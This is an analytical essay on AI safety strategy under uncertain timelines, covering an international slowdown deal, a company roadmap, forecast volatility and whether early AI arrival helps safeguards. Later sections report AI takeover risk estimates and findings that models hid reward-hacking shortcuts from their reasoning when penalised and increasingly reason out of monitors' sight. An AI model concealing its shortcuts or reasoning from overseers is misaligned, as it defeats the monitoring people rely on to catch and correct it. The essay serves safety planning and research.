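A common objection is that Washington or Beijing would never agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification can't settle who keeps the lead. China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, so the deal might be attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would have the opposite problem. Kokotajlo replies that an AI is far more likely than a nuclear weapon to turn on its owner, so each country has a selfish reason to slow down. That argument persuades only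 leaders who already believe in this danger, and in November Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement saw another political gap. If voters came to fear AI as much as the story supposes, a president might take over the AI companies instead of making a deal with China, because a takeover would be easier to explain in a campaign. The AI Futures Project also left open how disputes under the deal would be settled, preferring to let the countries work through each case.

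People who want to slow AI disagree about whether research should be open. The METR author at Planned Obsolescence thinks openness would make dangerous practices much easier to find and rules much easier to enforce, but acknowledges that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. A critic in a discussion with the AI Futures Project feared that published research would help somebody discover a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and would restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers from both countries. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use it secretly, so the deal might not last. One variant sharply limits the supply of chips instead of relying on secrecy. Its supporter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

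Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that a decade of research with human-level AIs would produce the right answers. He expects people and AIs to agree on a wrong solution, although the attempt might persuade leaders to stop altogether. Under a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, while people kept using today's safe systems. The AI Futures Project takes a full shutdown seriously but thinks it would be less stable and harder to win support for.

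According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the loudest objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is no reason to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but he decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan was the best available.

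### The roadmap for a company without a deal

The companion roadmap, still a rough draft, covers the case where a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and no deal holds them back. It has four phases:

1. The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive.
2. It then uses AI heavily for safety research while guarding against sabotage by the AI.
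3. When its AIs are capable enough to take over the remaining research, it stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on aligning them.
4. It hands the management of further AI development to those AIs, with some of its lead left so that they don't have to rush.

The company pauses late because more capable AIs can do more safety research in each month of the pause. But if it pauses too late, it may no longer be able to control the AIs. Even under this plan, the company can also use AI labour to try to push the deadline back a little, for instance by improving verification tools or showing governments the dangers.

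According to the roadmap, the most likely outcome is arguably that misaligned AI takes over. The roadmap still recommends its plan for a company with few better choices, and it expects real companies to behave less sensibly. If alignment looks too hard, the company could let its rivals overtake it and devote everything to safety, though the roadmap says few chief executives would be likely to agree.

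Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, which assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no effort on safety. A company relying on its own lead would have two to nine months for that work. These are one researcher's judgements, but they explain why the same people can work on both Plan A and a much worse plan. Greenblatt thought most effort should go into plans for companies that act without much help from governments.

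### Depending on a few companies and their first AIs

The plans that accept the deadline are more likely to have all their safeguards ready in time because they need fewer slow ones. If each safeguard has a 20% chance of being ready in 2028, as in the earlier example, needing two instead of five raises the chance of success from about one in 3,000 to one in 25. But the dangers that the other three were meant to reduce remain. Without an agreement, for example, a company could do everything Hobbhahn asks while a rival builds the same AI without precautions.

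The remaining measures could also fail together for new reasons. Readable reasoning, monitoring and security all take a company time or money, so strong competition could weaken them all at once. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. If copies of one model do the alignment research, monitor one another and look for security flaws, a single hidden fault in that model could also defeat all three. Hobbhahn wants experiments to test whether monitors that read a model's output fail in the same cases as monitors that read its internal activity. Companies could also use monitors built by other developers, as Plan A proposes.

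Plan A depends less on any one company, but it provides an extra decade for its other safeguards only if the deal happens. Greenblatt thinks even a weaker version would help, because countries could start with basic verification and transparency and improve them later. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests a rule that would reserve 80% of a company's computing power for customers and leave 20% for research. Such regulation would not have to wait for a treaty, and he expects it to slow both countries because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

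Some preparations, including better security, verification tools and clear demonstrations of risk, are useful whether or not governments manage to delay transformative AI. The plans conflict over how fast the most careful company should go. Clymer and Bowman want it to stay near the frontier until AI can do much of the research, while under Plan A it must accept a limit before that research gets out of control. A company that follows Clymer and Bowman's advice will also have investors and staff who expect it to continue when it should stop.

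## Planning when the forecast keeps moving

Hobbhahn, Clymer and Bowman all wrote their plans around a rough arrival date. Anyone who adopts such a plan has to decide what to do when the forecast behind it changes, as the AI Futures Project's did three times in 2026.

### Uncertainty and volatility

A forecast is uncertain if it spreads the probability over many years, and volatile if it keeps changing. Toby Ord's forecast, which spans almost a century, is very uncertain but steady. His figures in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), were much the same as those he gave in March. Kokotajlo's forecast has been both uncertain and volatile, moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

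Planners can deal with uncertainty once, by choosing a mix of projects that suits the whole range of dates, but they lose something each time they respond to volatility. Suppose a foundation supports four-year projects only while Kokotajlo's AGI median is more than four years away. It would have supported none in April 2025, started in August, and stopped in April 2026, about eight months into its first projects. A foundation that applied the same rule to Lifland's median would have supported them throughout, because his was always more than five years away.

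Abandoning a project wastes any work that is useful only when complete, and the staff then have to learn something else. If a team loses six months each time it changes direction, three changes in two years leave it six months for actual work. Funders can limit their losses by giving one-year grants, but this passes the risk on to researchers. A four-year project would need three renewals, and if each has an 80% chance, the project has a 51% chance of being funded to the end. Sensible researchers will propose shorter projects, even if longer ones are better.

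### What a missed date costs

Forecasters also lose credibility when their forecasts keep changing. In January 2026, newspapers reported on the AI Futures Project's new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which also ran in the Guardian, began by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a delay of about three years. It presented a post by Kokotajlo as his explanation of the revision, but he wrote the post in November, before the group released the model.

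The AI Futures Project objected, among other things, that several of the articles implied it had once been confident of 2027. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Its archive shows that it shortened its forecasts about nine weeks later, under the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By then, Kokotajlo had reversed more than half of the delay the newspapers had reported.

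The scenario's title made this kind of misunderstanding likely. In a discussion of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, one of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and that when he moved to 2028, changing the nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. A reader thought a date between 2028 and 2030 would have been wiser, because many people will dismiss the whole argument once 2027 passes. Another replied that it can also be prudent to warn people that a serious danger might come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%.

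Both readers have a point, but the risk to credibility is large even for a good forecaster. A perfectly calibrated median date passes without the event half the time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then, so a scenario set in that year would probably have looked wrong. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord observes that when academics name a year, they may mean a median, but most people hear the date after which they can complain.

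Some critics declare a forecast wrong before its date arrives. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main evidence was that five American companies were competing closely and none dominated, which he admitted could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Events in 2025 could not have disproved a forecast for 2027, but OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and the officials used the change of mood to argue against regulation.

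Gary Marcus warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that premature claims about AGI may leave nobody listening when it really arrives. Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 could be the next test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027 and found it unclear what probability Anthropic had in mind. If the company meant 30%, a miss would be the most likely result and would be little evidence about its judgement, but the public will probably still count it as a failure.

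Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a range. In the discussion of his essay, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader who had asked for advice worried that most people find such ranges too vague to be useful. Campaigners can also make arguments that don't depend on a particular year. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Obsolete that many people should be working on AGI even if it were merely possible within 30 years. That argument would still hold if 2027 passed without dramatic advances in AI, though it gives a government less reason to act this year.

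### When a forecast moves too much

Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, provide a way to check whether forecasters change their minds more than they learn. The test applies to the probability p that some event will happen. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain. Movement is the sum of the squares of all the changes in p. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average:

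expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

To see why, consider a single change from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Rational forecasters can't expect their next probability to be higher or lower than their current one, because if they did, they should change it now. So p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole expression.

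Suppose a forecaster says every few months how likely the Automated Coder is to arrive before 2030, and gives 50%, 30%, 60%, 40% and 70%:

movement = 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.26

fall in uncertainty = (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.04

The forecaster moved 6.5 times as much as the uncertainty fell, which suggests overreaction to the news but doesn't prove it, because the two quantities have to match only on average. Suppose someone forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. If the first is heads and the second is tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to zero. The movement is 0.31 and the uncertainty fell by 0.19, yet the forecaster made no mistake. When the first toss is tails, the movement is 0.06, and the average movement over all four outcomes equals the 0.19 fall in uncertainty.

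An AI forecaster may likewise have received strong evidence that happened to point first one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will have a total movement above 2.69 no more than 5% of the time. Their numerical work suggests that the true cut-off is about 1.3. The forecaster in the example would have to keep moving back and forth for about five times as long before the path of the forecasts alone justified rejecting the idea that the forecaster was rational.

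The test is more useful with many forecasts. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved 20% too much on average. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people in an experiment and in betting and financial markets reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If this holds for AI, planners should pay less attention to each new benchmark score and more to rare, detailed evidence such as METR's assessment of Anthropic. Todd's habit of forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one may have been an underreaction to strong evidence.

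Most published AI forecasts are hard to test for excessive movement because they give dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that even large swings in an expected value can be rational if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Median dates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2030 and about 5% for each year around then. If the chance of arrival before 2030 falls to 40%, the median moves to 2032. A newspaper could report a two-year delay, but the movement, measured as the squared change in probability, is only 0.01.

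Forecasters would have to keep giving probabilities for the same milestone, by the same date and under the same assumptions, to make their forecasts testable. The AI Futures Project has changed its milestones and, in August 2026, its assumptions about government intervention, so its forecasts have moved partly because the questions changed. The test also doesn't detect missed evidence, so someone who ignores all the news until the event happens can pass it with a steady but poor forecast.

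### Probability times impact

Even a perfect forecast would not tell people which timeline to prepare for. That also depends on how much they could achieve if it came true:

priority of a timeline = its probability × the good one could do if it happened

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought's Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimate the second factor, which they call leverage, for scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They consider how neglected and how dangerous each scenario is. They also consider how well the future would go without an AI takeover, which determines how much preventing one is worth.

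They therefore estimated the chance of a near-best future in each scenario, assuming that AI doesn't take over:

| Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities. For Taylor's 2027 figure, these are a 76% chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, a 97% chance of avoiding other catastrophes, a 57% chance that people with good enough values have power, and a 50% chance that they then avoid serious mistakes in working out and reconciling what they value. In the 2027 scenario, a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize control. By 2045, China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence. Taylor and MacAskill therefore both prefer 2035, which makes the future about 30% more valuable than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 50% more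 on MacAskill's.

On these estimates, and assuming the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, people working to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably could. Funders probably couldn't, since they would struggle to spend their money well in time, so they should aim closer to 2035. People trying to improve a future without a takeover should tentatively focus on 2045, because a takeover would make their work pointless and is less likely on longer timelines.

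The estimates are fragile. The authors differ almost fivefold on the value of the 2027 scenario, and they say they could easily have ranked it first on another day. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

The method also helps decide when a change in the forecast matters. Suppose the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario. A researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in 2027 or one in 2035, while a funder could manage half a point in 2027 or one in 2035. The researcher should prepare for 2027 unless 2035 is more than 1.4 times as likely. The funder should prepare for 2035 unless 2027 is more than 2.8 times as likely. If the forecast moves from equal odds to two to one in favour of 2027, neither has to change plans. Someone who fully accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast is probably beyond the funder's threshold too.

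Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, sorts strategies by how long they take to have an effect. Work on policy inside AI companies can help even on very short timelines, and US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Policy in China and in middle powers becomes more important on medium and long timelines. Building one's own career or the AI safety community also needs more time. People with identical forecasts should therefore often do different things. For example, someone at a leading AI company should generally focus on earlier dates than a high-school student should.

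Delaney also points out that the right date depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in AI arriving unusually early, so help is most needed there. If catastrophe is very likely, humanity's best chances may lie in AI arriving late, so it could make sense to prepare for that. Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about which date to plan for.

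Delaney suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. For Halstead's August forecast of the Automated Coder, that date falls between January 2027 and January 2029. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, because in theory one should add up an action's effects across all timelines.

### Three planning rules

Most organisations can't do that calculation for every decision, so they need a simpler rule. They could plan around the median forecast, prepare for the earliest plausible date, or keep a portfolio of projects that includes cheap early steps on slow ones.

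A median gives teams a common date, which makes them easier to coordinate. But a safeguard scheduled to finish on that date has a 50% chance of being late, and being a year late may be far worse than being a year early. The median also doesn't show how much the possible situations differ. Forethought read Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 as giving AGI a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. On those odds, a lobbyist who prepared only for the next president had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

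Planning for the earliest plausible date avoids most of that risk. One reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, but long-timeline work is less useful if AI comes early. Delaney agrees that switching from short to long timelines is generally easier than the reverse, because people who find they have more time can use some of it to replan.

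The earliest plausible date keeps getting later as the years pass. If it is always two years away, a planner who follows the rule for a decade could complete five two-year projects but would never start a six-year one. A six-year project that began in December 2020 would be finishing now. Delaney acknowledges that this is a problem for work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end.

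Ord compares the choice to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A town needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. He told Wiblin that no one person has to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each. The risk that AI comes too soon might cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still better. He thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete.

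A portfolio works best when the first steps on a slow project are cheap, because they then have high option value. The rule for deciding whether to pay for such a step is:

value of the step = (chance that it makes the safeguard ready in time × net benefit of having the safeguard in time) − cost of the step

Suppose a $2 million design study would let engineers finish a safeguard two years sooner, and having the safeguard in time would be worth $50 million after paying for the rest of the work. If there is a 20% chance that the safeguard will be ready in time only because of the study, the study is worth $8 million more than it costs. It would still be worth paying for if the chance were 5%, so the forecast can change a lot without changing the decision.

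Not every slow project can start small. As with SL5 data centres, the early work may include most of the construction. An option is also worth little if people learn too late to use it, and Ord himself expects the uncertainty about AI's arrival to last until it is almost here. But the most serious objection to a portfolio is that it can spread people too thinly. If AI arrives in 2027, slow projects will have taken effort away from the few safeguards that people could have finished. If a plan needs every safeguard, having five well started but unfinished may be worth hardly more than having none.

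How much this matters depends on who is planning. A small safety team may have to plan for a single date, and the people best placed to help in 2027 should probably do so. A government or large foundation has the resources to prepare for several dates, and would be reckless to ignore either the AI Futures Project's or the expert panel's. A portfolio is the best of the three rules for these larger institutions, provided they put enough into the urgent projects to finish them.

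Funders can also limit the harm from volatile forecasts by letting new forecasts affect new grants before existing ones. If a foundation funds four-year projects and a quarter of them end each year, a false alarm would redirect only a quarter of its money in the first year. A correct warning would also redirect only a quarter, so the foundation should decide in advance what evidence would justify stopping projects early.

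## Whether shorter timelines make some safeguards easier

Some people think an early arrival of advanced AI would have advantages, which also matters to planners choosing which dates to prepare for. They argue that takeoff would be slower because there would be less unused computing power, that fewer companies and countries would have to reach an agreement, that today's models are unusually easy to align and oversee, and that people would spend fewer years exposed to other catastrophes. These advantages would make up for lost preparation time only if they made a safeguard much quicker to build or much less necessary.

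### Unused computing power and the speed of takeoff

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known version of this argument in February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought shorter timelines would probably make coordination easier and takeoff slower, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". A slower takeoff, he argued, would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

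A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but that developers can't yet use to full effect, usually because they lack the right algorithm. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the new AI. Suppose running one AI researcher takes 1,000 chips and the world has a million. Developers who discover the algorithm today can run 1,000 AI researchers. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and they discover it seven years later, they can run about 610,000.

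This example depends on why the AI is late. If developers need seven more years because the AI requires 610 times as many chips, they will have none to spare when it arrives. An overhang builds up only if they are waiting for an idea, or have agreed to pause while chipmakers continue production. Altman's argument is therefore strongest against a pause that doesn't limit chip production. Plan A tries to address this problem by having countries destroy their newer data centres if the deal collapses.

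A reader of Altman's essay objected that an early arrival has an overhang too, because developers won't yet have bought all the chips they could. Computing power is still growing fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A company that uses a fifth of its chips for research and the rest for customers could also multiply its research computing power by five without buying more, by switching them all to research.

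Better software could also drive a fast takeoff without new chips. An AI that arrives early will probably be inefficient, which leaves more room for improvement afterwards. Forethought expects AI to automate software research before chip design or production, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. The evidence from other companies is weaker. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Both findings could be right, since they concern different companies. If METR is right about Anthropic, a takeoff beginning in 2027 could be fast.

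If takeoff were slower, the extra time could be very valuable. Suppose AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2035, and takeoff lasts two years instead of six months. Safety researchers lose seven years before human-level AI and gain a year and a half after it. They gain overall if each later year is worth more than about 4.7 earlier ones. One participant in the debate over Altman's essay thought most current safety work was at least ten times less valuable than work done close to the danger, but still believed that faster AI progress had done more harm than good since about GPT-3.

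### Fewer parties to an agreement

The argument that shorter timelines make coordination easier has held up better. Only a few companies, most of them American, can build the most capable models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments that wanted to limit frontier training in 2027 would have few companies to regulate and few suppliers to watch.

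Safeguards would probably have to cover more developers if AGI came later. In Forethought's note, MacAskill puts the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China at 95% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 80% if that happens by 2035 and 50% if it happens by 2045. China is also more likely to make its own advanced chips by the later dates, and better training methods would let more developers afford to build a model of a given ability.

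An agreement is easier to reach with fewer parties, because it can fail if one important party refuses. If each party has an independent 80% chance of accepting, the chance that all accept is 41% with four parties and 11% with ten. Fewer sites also need fewer inspectors. At ten inspectors per site, a country would need 200 inspectors for 20 sites, compared with 1,000 for 100 sites.

A company well behind the leaders in AI can evidently join them within a year, so the leading group is less stable than its small size suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of AI capabilities, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind the leading public models. An agreement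 that covered only the leaders would therefore give the world some months before others caught up, unless it also limited the supply of chips.

Early arrival may make each party less willing to stop, which could outweigh the advantage of having fewer parties. A leader who expects a decisive advantage within a year has more to lose by stopping than one who expects it in a decade. If each party's chance of accepting fell from 80% to below about 57%, four parties would be less likely to all agree than ten were before.

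Companies could try to agree among themselves, but competition law normally bars dominant firms from jointly restricting what they produce. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have advocated a coordinated slowdown, and that this would involve collusion that would otherwise be inappropriate. The companies would probably want a government's permission first. They can already cooperate on narrower problems, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on cryptography in December.

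### Models that learn from human text

Forethought suggests that the current way of building AI might be unusually safe. Today's models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and in doing so come to understand human values well. Developers can then train them to act on those values. It would probably be much harder to teach human goals to an AI that had been trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Superintelligence is more likely to be developed from today's models if it comes soon, because by 2045 developers may have switched to something quite different.

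This is a reasonable argument about which systems are easier to start from, but a model can understand human values without acting on them. Models also learn from what people write about lying and cheating. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents, including one during the UK AI Security Institute's testing, as evidence that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

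Rapid progress could also cancel the advantage, because Forethought, like Dung and Mai, expects that using weaker models to check stronger ones will work less well if capabilities rise quickly. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, even after accounting for the possibility that current models are safe.

A second possible advantage of current models is their readable reasoning, which Hobbhahn wants companies to preserve and monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a "unique opportunity" for safety, but acknowledged that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In 2026, researchers learned a good deal about how fragile it was.

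### Readable reasoning during 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what their written reasoning revealed. OpenAI considered this limitation reassuring because it makes it difficult for a model to hide a plan.

The result did not hold for every model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before OpenAI's test existed. Later testing showed that it had more control over its reasoning than any current model, so Google had released a model without this protection before anyone had a way to notice.

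In September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make less of its thinking visible. The model reportedly did part of its reasoning internally instead of in words. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt thought this might be the most serious setback for AI safety so far. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the longest chain of calculations in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was no more than twice as long as GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring a model's reasoning was fragile and becoming harder, but said changes in architecture were not the cause.

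Google described a different way to lose readable reasoning in October. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, developers had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Words about taking shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
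| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about shortcuts would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, but the mistake is easy to make and other companies have made it too.

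Companies can avoid that mistake by not applying such penalties to the reasoning. The causes that OpenAI studied in November are harder to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down as they get better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of the first stage of training. Some architectural changes have the same effect, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Pachocki's reply. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

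The AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion on 2 December from its tests of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes.

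AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested models only under explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

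These findings weaken the argument for early arrival. OpenAI's study suggests that much of the decline in the readability of AI reasoning comes with greater capability, not simply with the passage of time and changing fashions in AI design. An AI good enough to automate AI research might therefore be about equally hard to monitor whether it arrived in 2028 or 2035. Early arrival would then help only by avoiding a later switch to a less readable design, and the dispute over Astra suggests that companies may not wait until the 2030s to make that switch.

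### Fewer years exposed to other catastrophes

If superintelligence could prevent pandemics and wars between great powers, then reaching it sooner would leave less time for one of them to happen first. With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Counting from the end of 2026, this gives:

| Yearly risk | AI arrives in 2 years (2028) | In 9 years (2035) | In 24 years (2050) |
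|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 21.4% |

If the yearly risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.5%, moving AI's arrival from 2035 to 2028 avoids a 3.4% chance of such a catastrophe. That is worth having, but a small increase in the danger from AI would outweigh it. Suppose AI arriving in 2035 has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of escaping both kinds is then about 86%. AI arriving in 2028 could have at most about a 13.1% chance of causing one to do as well. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk ranged from 7% under Plan A to 75% with almost no effort on safety, so a few years of preparation could easily reduce the risk by more than three percentage points.

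The yearly risk probably isn't constant either. People can use the time to improve their defences. If they cut a 0.5% yearly risk by a tenth each year, the total risk over 24 years falls from 11.3% to 4.5%. But AI that falls short of superintelligence may raise the risk in the meantime, for example by helping more people to make biological weapons, and this would be a reason to get through the period quickly. A faster transition could make war more or less likely. Forethought notes that a slow takeoff gives countries more time to agree treaties, but that in a very sudden one a country might gain a decisive lead before its rival considered going to war.

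Taylor and MacAskill considered these possibilities and estimated that timelines make only a small difference. Assuming that neither AI nor a tiny group of people seizes power, Taylor puts the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century or so at 97% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 96% for 2035. MacAskill's estimates are 98.5% and 97%. They describe their figures as guesses. The argument also depends on advanced AI ending the other dangers when it arrives, which would happen only if it worked as intended and somebody used it for that purpose.

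### Which safeguards gain and which lose

| Claimed advantage | Standing at the end of 2026 | What it helps | What early arrival still leaves worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less unused computing power | Weak, because chips are growing fast and software could drive takeoff | Alignment research that needs human-level AI | Secure buildings and new regulators |
| Fewer parties | Strong, but likely to fade | International agreement and oversight of companies | Public support and the trust needed for a deal |
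| Safer, more readable models | Plausible for alignment, weakening for oversight | Monitoring, and research on current models | Alignment theory |
| Fewer years of other risks | Correct but probably small | No AI safeguard directly | Defences against pandemics and war |

Shorter timelines help treaties and oversight more than other safeguards, but not enough to make up for the lost time. Guest estimates that the United States and China would take four years to sign an agreement after becoming sufficiently worried. If that happened in January 2027 and they had to sign by the start of 2028, having fewer parties would need to cut those four years to one. But his estimate already includes much of this advantage, because it was mostly about two countries. Monitoring is quicker to set up, but the models being monitored are becoming harder to read.

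The other safeguards still take years to put in place, and an early arrival of advanced AI would not leave enough time. Having fewer leading companies doesn't make it faster to build an SL5 data centre or hire inspectors, and it doesn't give voters more time to start caring about frontier AI. It may help security slightly by reducing the number of sites to protect, although each site would then be a more valuable target.

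So the advantages matter mainly because they change which safeguards a planner should rely on, and much less because they make up for lost time. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 or 2028 should put more effort into a narrow deal among the few leading developers and their governments, and into monitoring models while their reasoning is still partly readable. Forethought adds that people working on AI safety have unusually good connections at today's leading companies and will probably have less influence if governments or Chinese developers take over. That is another reason to seek commitments from those companies now.

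Most of this would be good advice even to someone who expected AI in 2050. Governments can sign an agreement while there are few parties, and companies can keep reasoning readable, whether or not AI arrives early. Only two parts of the case favour early arrival itself: Forethought's point about human text, and the risk of other catastrophes. Neither looks large enough at present to justify hurrying.
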